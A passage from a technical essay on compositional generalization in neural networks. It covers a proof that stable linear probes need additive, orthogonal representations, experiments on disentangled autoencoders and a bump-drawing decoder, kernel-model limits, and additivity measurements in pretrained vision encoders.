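The rectangle satisfies transferability and stability. The parallelogram satisfies neither, although the linear probe $x - y > 0.5$ is correct for it. Someone whose data lacked only the combination 11 would find that probe and never notice a problem.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with a result from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). If a linear classifier can separate the classes and there is no penalty on large weights, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier. The boundary of this classifier perpendicularly bisects the shortest segment between the convex hulls of the two classes, where the convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points. If we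 scale the weight vector $w$ so that the nearest training points score $+1$ and $-1$, the segment is the vector $2w/\|w\|^2$.

In a small training set centered on $c$, only one member, $c'$, differs from $c in concept $i$. Because $z_{c'}$ is the only example of its class, it must be one of the points nearest the boundary, so it scores exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Every combination in the grid is the only example of its class in some valid training set, and stability makes the probe the same in all of these sets. The probe for concept $i$ therefore gives every combination a score of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, whatever the values of the other concepts.

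The shortest segment from $z_{c'}$ ends at some weighted average $p$ of the other training points, possibly between them. Let $\lambda_j$ be the weight of the point that differs from $c$ in concept $j$. That point is the only one in the average with the other value of $j$, so the probe for $j$ gives $p$ a score of $(1 - 2\lambda_j)$ times the score it gives $z_c$.

Now center the training set on $c'$ instead. The point $z_c$ becomes the only example of its class, and the shortest segment from it ends at another average $q$, with weights $\gamma_j$. Stability gives both segments the same length and opposite directions, so

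$$p - z_{c'} = z_c - q .$$

Multiplying both sides by the weights of the probe for $j$ gives $-2\lambda_j = 2\gamma_j$. Neither $\lambda_j$ nor $\gamma_j$ can be negative, so both are zero. This holds for every $j$ other than $i$, so $z_c$ is the only possible endpoint.

Changing concept $i$ from 0 to 1 therefore always adds the same vector, $2w_i/\|w_i\|^2$, so the representation is additive. This change doesn't affect the score for concept $j$, so $w_j^\top w_i = 0$ and the two concepts' directions are orthogonal.

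Uselis and colleagues write out the proof only for small training sets, but it also applies to large ones. A valid large set can contain all the combinations with one value of concept $i$ and a single combination with the other value, so any combination can again be the only example of its class. Moving one class's hull along the segment therefore makes it coincide with the other's. The scores for the other concepts then show which corner lands on which.

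### The converse and the minimum dimension

Conversely, if a binary grid is additive and orthogonal, max-margin probes trained on any valid set satisfy all three requirements. By Pythagoras' theorem, a difference in any other concept can only increase the distance between two points, so no two points with different values of concept $i$ are closer than a pair that differs in $i$ alone. Every valid set contains such a pair, because the grid consists of $2^{k-1}$ of them and a set of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations must include both members of at least one. All the training sets therefore yield the same probe.

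If linear probes classify all combinations of $k$ concepts correctly, the representation must have at least $k$ dimensions. This is a separate result that does not assume stability or anything about training. In $d$ dimensions, $k$ boundaries create at most $\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$ regions. When $d < k$, this is less than the $2^k$ regions needed to separate all the combinations.

The number of values per concept does not affect this minimum. For example, twenty camera locations could lie at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 20$ on a single line, and the linear scores $2jx - j^2$ would pick out the right one because the score is largest when $j = x$. The minimum rises if each probe must give one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch. Then $k$ concepts with $n$ values each need at least $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions, or 39 instead of 2 for two concepts with 20 values each. When Uselis and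 colleagues optimized the points and probes directly, ordinary cross-entropy needed close to $k$ dimensions for 99 percent accuracy, and a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about $2k$.

A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so linear probes cannot read every combination of those concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a network can encode concepts linearly even though a linear probe cannot recover them. It also argues that recovering them takes a nonlinear method that exploits their sparsity (few are active at once). The minimum of $k$ dimensions thus limits linear readouts of the full grid, not the number of concepts a network can store.

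### What exact stability adds

Transferability alone requires neither orthogonality nor additivity. If the top edge of the rectangle shifts slightly to the right, so that 01 and 11 are at $(0.2, 1)$ and $(1.2, 1)$, the cosine between the two steps becomes about 0.2. For both concepts and all four training sets, the max-margin probe still classifies the missing point correctly. Only stability fails, because the boundary for the first concept is $x = 0.5$, $x = 0.7$ or $5x - y = 2.5$, depending on the training set. Moving a single corner of the rectangle slightly also breaks additivity, and the probe still classifies every missing point correctly.

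If an additive representation encodes two concepts with steps $a$ and $b$, the probes start to make mistakes when $|a \cdot b|$ exceeds half the squared length of the shorter step, or a cosine above 0.5 if the steps are equally long. With two concepts, the directions therefore only need to be at least roughly 60 degrees apart for the probes to be accurate on new combinations.

The tolerance for overlap shrinks as concepts are added, because small overlaps accumulate. Suppose $k$ concepts have equally long steps and every pair has a cosine of $\rho$ or $-\rho$. Then, for some small training set, all the overlaps with concept $i$ push the score in the same wrong direction, and some combination is misclassified once $(k-1)\rho$ exceeds 0.5. With 11 concepts, a cosine just above 0.05 is enough. This is a worst case over both training sets and combinations, so average accuracy could remain high.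 But this accumulation is a better reason than exact stability to expect near-orthogonality in a network that handles many concepts.

Without a penalty on large weights, the weights keep growing during training, and the probability of the right answer tends to 1 for every correctly classified picture. In that limit, any two accurate readouts agree on every picture in the grid, so stability requires nothing beyond accuracy, and the slightly shifted rectangle would satisfy it despite not being orthogonal. The proof avoids this by fixing the scale of the weights and requiring the probabilities to agree throughout the representation space.

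The proof also works under a weaker condition, that all valid training sets produce the same boundary. When a class has only one example, that example is never farther from the max-margin boundary than the points on the other side. If the boundary never changes, each combination can be the single example in turn, so all the distances must be equal, and the rest of the proof follows. Real probes trained on different data will still almost never have identical boundaries. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and suggest studying approximate or average-case versions.

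### The other premises

The theory represents each combination as a single point, but pictures of the same combination vary. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this variation matters. Four groups are centered at the corners of a square, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and the points in each group scatter around its center with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The training data contain no points from the group at $(-1, -1)$.

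A probe that classifies by the sign of $x$ would get 16 percent of the missing group wrong. A linear discriminant, the linear classifier computed from the class means, their shared spread and the class sizes, gets 42 percent of it wrong. It also uses $y$, because a low $y$ occurs only with a positive $x$ in the training data. So when groups overlap, additive and orthogonal centers are not enough for standard training to succeed.

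The account of training is also idealized. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) confirm in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, with a fixed step size, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution extremely slowly. After $t$ steps, the error shrinks as $1/\log t$, which only halves between a thousand steps and a million. They also show that losses with heavier tails than the logistic loss need not lead to the max-margin solution. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same slow convergence when the step size is too large for the loss to fall steadily.

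Another gap is that the theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linear predictors without a separate bias term. If gradient descent trains the bias as one more weight, it favors solutions with a small bias too, so the result depends on where the grid lies relative to the origin. For the rectangle with 00 missing, the limit is the boundary $2x - 0.5y = 0.5$ instead of $x = 0.5$. That probe still classifies 00 correctly but breaks stability. Centering the rectangle on the origin restores the expected boundary.

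The theory assumes a fixed encoder that has already mapped all $2^k$ combinations to points. This assumption suits the case where a researcher trains probes on a frozen network, but it doesn't reflect how the network was trained. An encoder normally learns from one dataset that lacks many combinations, and it may map a new combination to an unexpected point. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of assuming a fixed encoder remains an open question.

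The theory also doesn't cover nonlinear readouts directly. Uselis and colleagues treat the nonlinear layers of a readout as part of the encoder, so the conclusion applies to the last layer before the final linear step, and earlier layers can have any geometry. This approach requires the nonlinear layers to stay the same when the training set changes. If someone retrains a small nonlinear readout on each new set of combinations, the theorem doesn't apply because the representation is no longer fixed.

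The proof is also limited to binary concepts. Uselis and colleagues test real networks against what they call the natural extension to concepts with several values, which is plausible, but Proposition 1 does not prove it.

### Conditions that are sufficient

Other theories assume some structure and prove that generalization follows. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, assume an additive representation and show that two observed combinations per concept value are then enough for perfect generalization. Additivity makes it possible to calculate the missing representations. In the parallelogram,

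$$z_{01} = z_{00} + z_{11} - z_{10} = (0,0) + (2,1) - (1,0) = (1,1).$$

With this reconstructed point added to the training set, the max-margin probe becomes $x - y > 0.5$, which classifies all four points correctly. The parallelogram therefore contained enough information for generalization, and the original probe failed because its training method does not use the grid. Orthogonal features compensate for that limitation, but the task itself does not require them.

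Mahajan and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to probability distributions. They assume that the probability of a picture $x$ given its attributes $z$ has the form

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)} \exp\Big(-\sum_i E_i(x, z_i)\Big),$$

with one function $E_i$ for each attribute and a constant $Z(z)$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The attributes can then interact in the picture in complicated ways, as long as the log-probability splits into one term per attribute. Groups of points scattered equally around the corners of a parallelogram satisfy this too, so the assumption does not require orthogonality.

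Compositional risk minimization trains a classifier with one additive term for each attribute value and an offset for each observed combination. It then calculates the offsets for unseen combinations from the training data. The guarantee covers a new combination if its list of attribute values, written as zeros and ones, is a weighted sum of observed lists with weights that add up to 1 (an affine combination). In Waterbirds, for example, the list for a waterbird on land equals the list for a landbird on land, minus the list for a landbird on water, plus the list for a waterbird on water. No method can guarantee more without further assumptions.

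With two attributes, the condition can be drawn as a graph that links any two observed combinations sharing a value. Generalization extends to all combinations of the values within each linked group, but not across groups. If coyotes appear only at the desert cameras and bobcats only at the woodland ones, the two groups are not linked, and the guarantee does not cover a bobcat in the desert. If one linked group includes all 15 animal classes and all 20 cameras, observing 34 of the 300 pairs can be enough to generalize to the rest.

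Mahajan and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks after removing one group from training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy, averaged over which group was removed, was 43.0 percent with ordinary training and 78.7 percent with their method. Their method without the calculated offsets reached 55.7 percent. On NICO++, which has 360 groups, the gain was much smaller, from 35.3 to 40.3 percent. All these tests started from pretrained networks, and the method needs a label for every attribute, including the background.

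Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, work in the other direction, from concepts to pictures. Their model receives the properties of two simple shapes and draws them, one partly covering the other. They prove that it will draw new pairs correctly if it matches the true process on the training data and three main conditions hold. The model must already contain the correct rule for combining the two shapes, the training data must include every version of each shape, and the training pairs must vary enough to reveal every part of a covered shape.

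Wiedemer and colleagues compared two networks on training data in which only one shape varied at a time. Both explained about 95 percent of the variance on familiar pairs. Across all pairs, the network with the combination rule built in still explained 95 percent, while the unstructured network did worse than predicting the average picture. In another experiment, they changed the combination rule so that no training data could satisfy their third condition. The network still generalized, so their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

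*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) presents a condition as necessary and sufficient for compositional generalization in arbitrary networks. The condition concerns whether the network's computation matches the task's compositional structure, along with properties of the training data and regularization. The two claims of necessity do not conflict because they use different definitions of success.

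### What a necessary condition permits one to conclude

Proposition 1 implies that if an encoder's representations of a binary grid are not additive or not orthogonal, max-margin probes on that encoder must fail one of the requirements for some valid training set. It does not show whether the probes misclassify a combination or classify every combination correctly and only differ in their probabilities. For the slightly shifted rectangle, they only differ in their probabilities, which is harmless.

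The theorem has no approximate version, so it does not imply that a network with good but imperfect generalization must be nearly additive. It also does not imply that a network with a higher additivity score will generalize better. Uselis and colleagues do find that additivity scores correlate with generalization among pretrained vision models, but that evidence is separate from the theorem.

The converse applies when the whole grid is additive, including combinations absent from training. Making only the training combinations additive does not guarantee generalization, because it does not determine where the encoder will put the others. Even networks given perfectly disentangled inputs can still fail on new combinations.

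Most importantly for contamination, the theorem covers only values in the grid. In the contaminated two-neuron network from earlier, two animals and two familiar backgrounds make a grid of four points. A max-margin probe for the animal, trained on any three of these points, classifies the fourth correctly. But a background outside the grid can still move both animals to the same point, where the probe cannot tell them apart.

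## Why disentangled features often fail to produce new combinations

In a disentangled representation, one coordinate might hold an object's shape and another its position. A network that has learned what each coordinate does should then be able to draw a square on the right of a picture, even if every square in its training data was on the left. Early experiments gave some support to this idea, but *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that in later experiments these successes did not extend to harder tests.

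### Autoencoders with missing combinations

Most of these experiments used variational autoencoders, or VAEs. An encoder compresses a picture $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called latents, and a decoder redraws the picture from them. A popular variant, the β-VAE, minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution over latents, $q(z \mid x)$, is from a fixed normal distribution $p(z)$. Raising $\beta$ above 1 reduces how much information the latents carry about the input and tends to make different latents encode different factors. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize statistical dependence between the latents more directly.

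Higgins and colleagues had reported that a disentangled model could draw a room with a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor, a combination absent from its training data. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, objected that it was unclear what else the training data had left out. They designed tests of increasing difficulty on dSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and two position coordinates:

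- In the easiest test, they divided each factor's range into three and removed one of the resulting 243 blocks, which contained small ellipses in the bottom-right corner within a certain range of rotations.
- In a harder test, they removed every square in the right half of the picture, about a sixth of the data. Squares still appeared on the left, and other shapes on the right.
- In an extrapolation test, they removed everything in the right half.

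They ran similar tests on 3DShapes, which shows colored objects in a colored room. The harder test removed every oblong object with a hue in the upper half of the scale.

The models included ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, with widely varying scores on $D$, the disentanglement part of DCI. All could reconstruct the pictures from the missing block, but none could reconstruct the combinations held out in the harder test. More disentangled models did no better, though their errors differed. Entangled models tended to put a blob in the right place, while disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there instead of the square.

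Success on the easiest test is weak evidence that a model can combine features in new ways. An ellipse left out of training differs only slightly in size or rotation from ellipses in the training data, so a model can succeed by interpolating between similar pictures. Leaving out all squares in one half of the picture removes most of the similar examples.

Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, which are perfectly disentangled. The decoder had lower reconstruction error than the full autoencoders but still failed to generate the combinations missing from training.

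A network might not need to use a picture's factors separately to redraw it, so the experiments also included a task that requires this. The network received two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first picture with the shape from the second. The reconstruction errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Missing from training | $D$ | Error in training | Error on missing pictures |
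|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A range of one factor | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The training task produced high disentanglement without extra pressure from $\beta$, but the error was still about seven times as high on a missing range of combinations. Each row of the table describes a different model, and the model tested on the missing range had the lowest $D$, so the table alone does not rule out that a more disentangled model would have done well on that range.

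### Errors that begin in the encoder

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the harder test with models whose latents matched the true factors more closely, usually with alignment scores above 0.95. The models still failed on dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D (images of objects on a robot arm).

The failure began in the encoder. For combinations of factors seen in training, each latent tracked one factor closely. For combinations left out of training, the encoder often placed images among the latents of familiar combinations, so a square on the right could get the code of another shape on the right. This shift was clearest on dSprites and 3DShapes, and milder on MPI3D. A high disentanglement score on the training combinations therefore did not guarantee a disentangled code for the others.

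The encoder contributed to the failure too. When Montero and colleagues removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values directly, it made similar errors. The encoder also failed when they paired it with a frozen decoder from a model trained on every combination.

The same models did succeed when the missing combination involved factors that control different parts of the picture. They could redraw new pairings of floor and wall color in 3DShapes, and of object shape and background color in MPI3D. A floor pixel depends only on the floor color, so the model can learn the two colors separately. Shape and position, by contrast, jointly determine pixels. This distinction may explain some of the earlier positive results, such as the room with blue walls and a magenta floor.

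A decoder designed to help with position gave a similar result. When circles were the only shape, it could produce them in the middle of the picture even though the training images had none there. When Montero and colleagues added squares and removed only the squares from the middle of the training images, it failed to produce squares there.

### Reading factors from a frozen code

A representation could be useful even if its decoder produces poor images, so other researchers trained new readouts on frozen encoders. Schott and colleagues tested 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models on dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D and a set of generated celebrity faces. To test new combinations, they removed one corner of the space of factor values from training, such as small squares and large hearts. For the four approaches designed to disentangle factors, a small nonlinear network read the factors from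 the frozen codes. None of the 17 approaches reliably recovered the factors across the different tests, and performance fell as the pictures became more realistic. The models were somewhat modular. When one factor was outside its training range, they tended to predict a value inside that range, but they still predicted the other factors fairly accurately.

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, trained β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs on a random 10 percent of dSprites or of real photographs from MPI3D. They then fitted linear readouts with as few as 100 labeled pictures and tested them on the other 90 percent. On dSprites, raising $\beta$ increased the disentanglement scores but made the readouts worse on new combinations. In most cases the best setting was $\beta = 0$, which puts no pressure on the model to disentangle.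 Four disentanglement measures, including DCI, had no positive correlation with generalization.

This result does not isolate the effect of disentanglement. A higher $\beta$ also removes information from the code, so a readout may do worse because the code no longer contains the factors. The random split is also an easier test than removing a range. On dSprites, the training set contains about 18,000 pictures, and there are only 1,024 pairs of horizontal and vertical positions, so nearly every pair of factor values occurs in training. Almost all the new combinations are new only in how they combine three or more factors.

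Xu and colleagues found that the layers just before or after the latents usually supported better linear readouts than the latents themselves. They also trained autoencoders whose encoder sends the decoder a message of discrete symbols, as if in an invented language. With few labels, readouts from the layer that processes this message generalized better than those from the VAEs. But the standard measure of the messages' compositional structure didn't predict generalization well either.

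The most favorable results came from representing each factor with a vector instead of a single number. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in four disentangling methods, following the protocol of Xu and colleagues with 500 labels. The table gives the scores on 3DShapes, with the one-number version before each arrow and the vector version after it.

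| Method | DCI | $R^2$ on new combinations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 → 0.31 | 0.45 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.98 |
| Structural autoencoder | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| VCT (a transformer) | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.58 → 0.80 |

Here $R^2$ is the share of variance in the factor values that a linear regression explains. Vectors improved generalization for all four methods, including on MPI3D, but did not consistently improve disentanglement. For β-TCVAE, for example, the DCI disentanglement score fell by half while accuracy doubled.

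A likely reason is that a vector can give a linear readout several functions of a factor such as hue. A linear regression cannot recover the hue from a single latent that places colors along a line in an arbitrary order. Yang, Wang and colleagues also found that longer vectors generalized better. Among the vector-based models, accuracy rose with disentanglement, but $R^2$ did not. Good generalization and good disentanglement are therefore compatible, but most of the gain in the table seems to come from the vectors' extra capacity.

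### Transfer on a robot

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, found a clearer benefit. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on a million simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube. The pictures varied in the finger's three joint angles and the cube's position, rotation and color. Some models learned from pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor, and 29 percent of these models reached a DCI score above 0.99.

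The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colors. In one test, the readouts were trained only on red cubes and then tested on predicting the other factors for cubes in the other seven colors. More disentangled codes gave smaller errors, and the correlation was strong for decision-tree readouts and mild for small neural networks. Trees benefit because they split on one coordinate at a time. If color has its own coordinate, that coordinate is nearly constant among red cubes, so splitting on it does little to improve the tree's predictions during training. In an entangled code, a change of color also changes the coordinates the tree uses to predict the other factors.

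The benefit was smaller when the inputs were also new to the encoder. Disentanglement correlated more weakly with accuracy on cube colors absent from the encoder's training pictures, and hardly at all on photographs of the real robot. In both cases, adding noise to the training pictures helped more than disentanglement did. With this noise added, the readouts located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5 percent of the cube's range on each axis.

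When the task is to predict the joint angles, the cube's color is a background feature. In the experiment, a disentangled code helps a readout ignore a background that appeared in the encoder's training data but not the readout's. It helps much less when the background did not appear in the encoder's training data, which is when contaminated neurons fail.

### Drawing a bump from perfect coordinates

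One can always doubt whether a learned code was disentangled enough. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed that doubt in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* by giving a decoder perfectly disentangled inputs. The decoder receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and must draw an $N \times N$ pixel image with a single blurred dot, or bump, at that position. Training covers every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but leaves out the combinations that place the bump in a central square or, in other runs, in a corner.

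They encoded the coordinates in several ways, always with separate inputs for $x$ and $y$. One encoding uses a separate input for every possible value of each coordinate (a one-hot code). Another uses two numbers whose sizes give the position. The main decoder was a small convolutional network, and they also tried a fully connected one.

None of these decoders learned to draw bumps throughout the missing region. Some drew them correctly near the edge, where bumps overlap with those in the training pictures. Farther in, they drew several bumps at once, typically lined up with the requested position horizontally or vertically.

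Liang and colleagues explain this as a superposition of remembered pictures. If $D$ is the decoder, its picture for a missing combination is approximately

$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar y) + D(\bar x, y),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average input codes for each coordinate over the training set. The first term is roughly a blend of the training pictures with the right $x$, and the second a blend of those with the right $y$.

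A kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity between two inputs, expresses the same idea. Let $\kappa_x$ be 1 if two inputs have the same $x$ and 0 otherwise, and define $\kappa_y$ likewise. The kernel that matches the decoder's behavior is

$$K = \kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x \kappa_y,$$

which is 1 if the inputs share either coordinate. Suppose someone requests a bump at $(14, 14)$, in the missing square. Training pictures with bumps at $(14, 3)$ and $(25, 14)$ both have a similarity of 1, and one at $(3, 5)$ has a similarity of 0. Averaging all the pictures with a similarity of 1 gives a faint cross with a gap in the middle, because no training picture has a bump there. Liang and colleagues compared the generated pictures with the training pictures and found similarities close to this pattern.

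The decoder thus used the coordinates separately, but it used them to look up pictures rather than to combine positions. Something similar happened with only one factor. A network was trained to draw a rotated digit 4 without any examples between 160 and 200 degrees. It filled the gap with blends of the pictures at the two edges.

### How factorization fades from layer to layer

To see what happened to the separate coordinates inside the decoder, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's representation moves when $x$ or $y$ changes slightly. If those movements are the vectors $f_x$ and $f_y$, their factorization score is

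$$1 - \frac{|f_x \cdot f_y|}{\|f_x\|^2 + \|f_y\|^2}.$$

The score equals 1 when the movements are at right angles and has a minimum of 0.5, when they are of equal length and along the same line. Both the score and the accuracy of linear probes for $x$ and $y$ declined with depth. The layers also stretched or compressed the missing region relative to the rest.

The decline is consistent with later layers mixing the coordinates again, but it does not show that mixing causes the failure. The fully connected decoders also failed, although they distorted the missing region in the opposite direction. In the digit experiment, the representations stayed smooth, but the network still blended memorized images.

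The score also measures only local orthogonality. Away from the image edges, correct pictures of a round bump would score 1, since moving the bump sideways and moving it upward change the pixels in orthogonal ways. But those pictures are far from additive. Moving a bump from left to right changes different pixels depending on its vertical position, so no fixed vector represents the move. A decoder that draws bumps therefore has to be non-additive at some layer, but it needs to preserve a rule for combining the coordinates.

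### Forcing each factor into pixel space

Such a rule is easy to write down. If a network first draws a vertical stripe at $x$ and a horizontal stripe at $y$, pixel $(i, j)$ receives 1 from each stripe that crosses it. One ReLU per pixel then finishes the job:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{1}\{i = x\} + \mathbf{1}\{j = y\} - 1\big).$$

The result is 1 where the stripes cross and 0 everywhere else. A small network can therefore represent the correct solution, at least for a one-pixel bump, but training on bumps alone doesn't produce it. Liang and colleagues found two ways to encourage it.

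One remedy is to change the architecture by giving each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ its own $N \times N$ matrix, the same size as the picture, and building the picture from those matrices. Without further constraints, this network had the lowest error in the training region and the highest in the missing one. The constraints tested were an entropy penalty, which favors matrices made of only a few patterns, each the product of a column and a row, and a variance penalty, which favors columns and rows with little variation. With both penalties, the matrices turned into stripes and the network drew bumps in the missing region. The entropy penalty alone helped only slightly, while the variance penalty alone helped much more but raised the error on familiar positions.

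The other way is to add $2N$ pictures of single stripes to the training data, one for each value of $x$ and of $y$, with the unused coordinate set to −1. A decoder trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes when given both coordinates, although it had never seen them combined. Adding some bumps from outside the missing region taught it to keep only the crossing. In the trained network, neurons in early layers responded in stripes and those in later layers to compact spots, much like the two steps above.

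To place 90 percent of the test pictures correctly, decoders trained on bumps alone needed a number of pictures that grew roughly as $N^3$. Adding stripes to the training set reduced this to about $7N$ bumps plus $2N$ stripes, or 252 pictures for $N = 28$. Doubling the width of the picture would multiply the requirement by eight for bumps alone and by two with stripes. The accuracy measure depends only on the position of the strongest pixel, so crossing stripes count as correct even though they are not a bump.

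Stripe pictures may help partly because they give the decoder examples of lighting pixels deep inside the missing region. Those pixels are dark in every bump picture. This explanation is simpler than factorization, but it cannot account for every failure, because the dSprites models had seen other shapes on the right and still could not draw squares there. The architectural remedy also worked without stripe pictures. Liang and colleagues present both remedies as promising directions but have not yet tested them on realistic pictures.

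### Tasks that addition can and cannot solve

The superposition formula adds one term that depends on $x$ to another that depends on $y$. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) prove that kernel models, which keep a representation fixed and train only a linear readout, can only produce sums of this form on new pairs. Very wide networks can also behave like kernel models. The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, as it does for one-hot codes.

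For two components, the proof takes a few lines. A kernel model's output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, $f(z) = \sum_i a_i K(z, z_i)$. Let $K$ be $k_0$, $k_1$ or $k_2$ when two inputs share zero, one or two components. A new pair shares both components with no training example, so $k_2$ never appears and

$$f(z) = k_0 \sum_i a_i \;+\; (k_1 - k_0)\Big(\sum_{i:\ \text{same } z_1} a_i + \sum_{i:\ \text{same } z_2} a_i\Big).$$

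The first sum is a constant, the second depends only on $z_1$, and the third depends only on $z_2$. On training pairs, the model can also use $k_2$ to memorize any answer, so a perfect training score doesn't show whether the task is additive. With more than two components, the model can also add terms for partial combinations that occurred in training.

This computation can add two numbers given as symbols. If each symbol has a hidden value and the target is the sum of the two values, the model needs only one term per symbol.

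Transitive equivalence is a task it cannot solve. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must decide whether two items belong together. After learning that A matches B and B matches C, it should conclude that A matches C. Let a positive output mean "same group", and suppose that the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all missing from training. Correct answers require

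$$f_1(A) + f_2(C) > 0, \quad f_1(D) + f_2(F) > 0, \quad f_1(A) + f_2(F) < 0, \quad f_1(D) + f_2(C) < 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the sum of all four terms is positive, but adding the last two shows that it is negative. So no additive model can satisfy them all, even though its inputs identify the two items perfectly.

Drawing a bump raises the same difficulty. The pixel at $(i, j)$ should be bright for one pair of coordinates and dark for the others. If several values of each coordinate fall in the missing region, no sum of an $x$ term and a $y$ term can give exactly those outputs. The decoder trained on stripes and bumps can draw these bumps, so it exceeds the limits described by kernel theory. Unlike kernel models, trained networks can change their internal features.

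Solvable tasks can go wrong as well. A nonlinear layer usually represents specific pairs in addition to single components, and the readout spreads its weight over both. Whatever it assigns to a pair helps only with that pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. For symbolic addition, they show that the model's answer on new pairs is the true sum multiplied by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}.$$

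Here $S$ measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the representation doesn't encode pairs at all. $p$ is the number of symbols that appear in training with every possible partner. The formula assumes that the hidden values average zero, both overall and among those $p$ symbols. If $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, $m$ is 0.67 and the model answers 4 when the sum is 6. With $p = 5$, $m$ rises to 0.91. In a ReLU network with random weights, added depth eventually makes the full combination dominate the representation, so a very deep network acts as a lookup table even when its input is perfectly disentangled.

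The other problem is that models can learn a shortcut. In one task, a context signal indicates which of two features determines the answer, category 1 or category 2. The hardest version omits every training example in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining examples, a model can be right two thirds of the time using only the context, by answering 1 when the first feature matters and 2 when the second does. This rule is always wrong on the omitted examples, and kernel models that relied on the context scored 0 percent on them.

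Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, using pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs as the components. An additive model predicted the networks' outputs on new combinations well. The networks' sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance. The theory therefore describes deep networks fairly well on tasks that addition can solve, but these experiments did not test whether networks are equally limited on other tasks.

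### A code at one layer and the layers after it

If a code assigns a different point to every combination, a function of that code can give each combination any output. It can therefore be right on all the training combinations and wrong on all the others. This means that a disentangled code at one layer does not constrain what later layers do with new combinations. That depends on the architecture, the training data and the solutions that gradient descent favors, which Liang and colleagues changed with their matrices and stripes.

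These failures are consistent with the theorem that reliable generalization requires additive, orthogonal features. The theorem concerns linear readouts that recover each concept from a fixed code, while most of the failures involve learned nonlinear decoders that must produce a picture. In the bump experiment, a linear probe on the one-hot input could recover $x$ and $y$ for every missing combination, but the decoder had the harder task of computing an output that depends on both. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so examples in which disentanglement was not enough cannot refute it.

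The theorem's converse applies only if the missing combinations also fit the additive, orthogonal grid, so the failures do not contradict it either. The encoders in *Lost in Latent Space* had that structure only on the combinations they were trained on. The representations that cause a memorization leak encode specific pairs, so they are not additive. A high DCI score, which Xu and colleagues used to compare their models, guarantees neither additivity nor orthogonality.

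A counterexample to the necessity claim would be a frozen code that is clearly non-additive or non-orthogonal, but from which max-margin probes recover every concept with the same probabilities, whichever valid set of combinations they are trained on. None of these experiments tested for one. They varied disentanglement and measured success, but did not check whether the successful models had additive features.

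## Tests on pretrained vision models

Xu and colleagues found no link between higher disentanglement scores and better readouts on new combinations in the variational autoencoders they trained. Large pretrained image encoders look more promising. Uselis and colleagues measured additivity directly in 28 of them and found that linear probes did better on held-out combinations when the encoder was more additive. It is much less clear whether additivity is why the probes did better.

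### Measuring additivity in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

The encoders have between 22 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The SigLIP models, like CLIP, learned from captioned images, while the DINO models learned from images alone. Uselis and colleagues ran the encoders on three datasets that contain every combination of a fixed list of concept values.

| Dataset | Pictures | Concepts (number of values) |
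|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | 39,168 computer-rendered animals | Background (64), animal (68), size (3), texture (3) |
| dSprites | 180,000 simple shapes | Color (10), shape (3), size (6), rotation (10), two position coordinates (10 each) |
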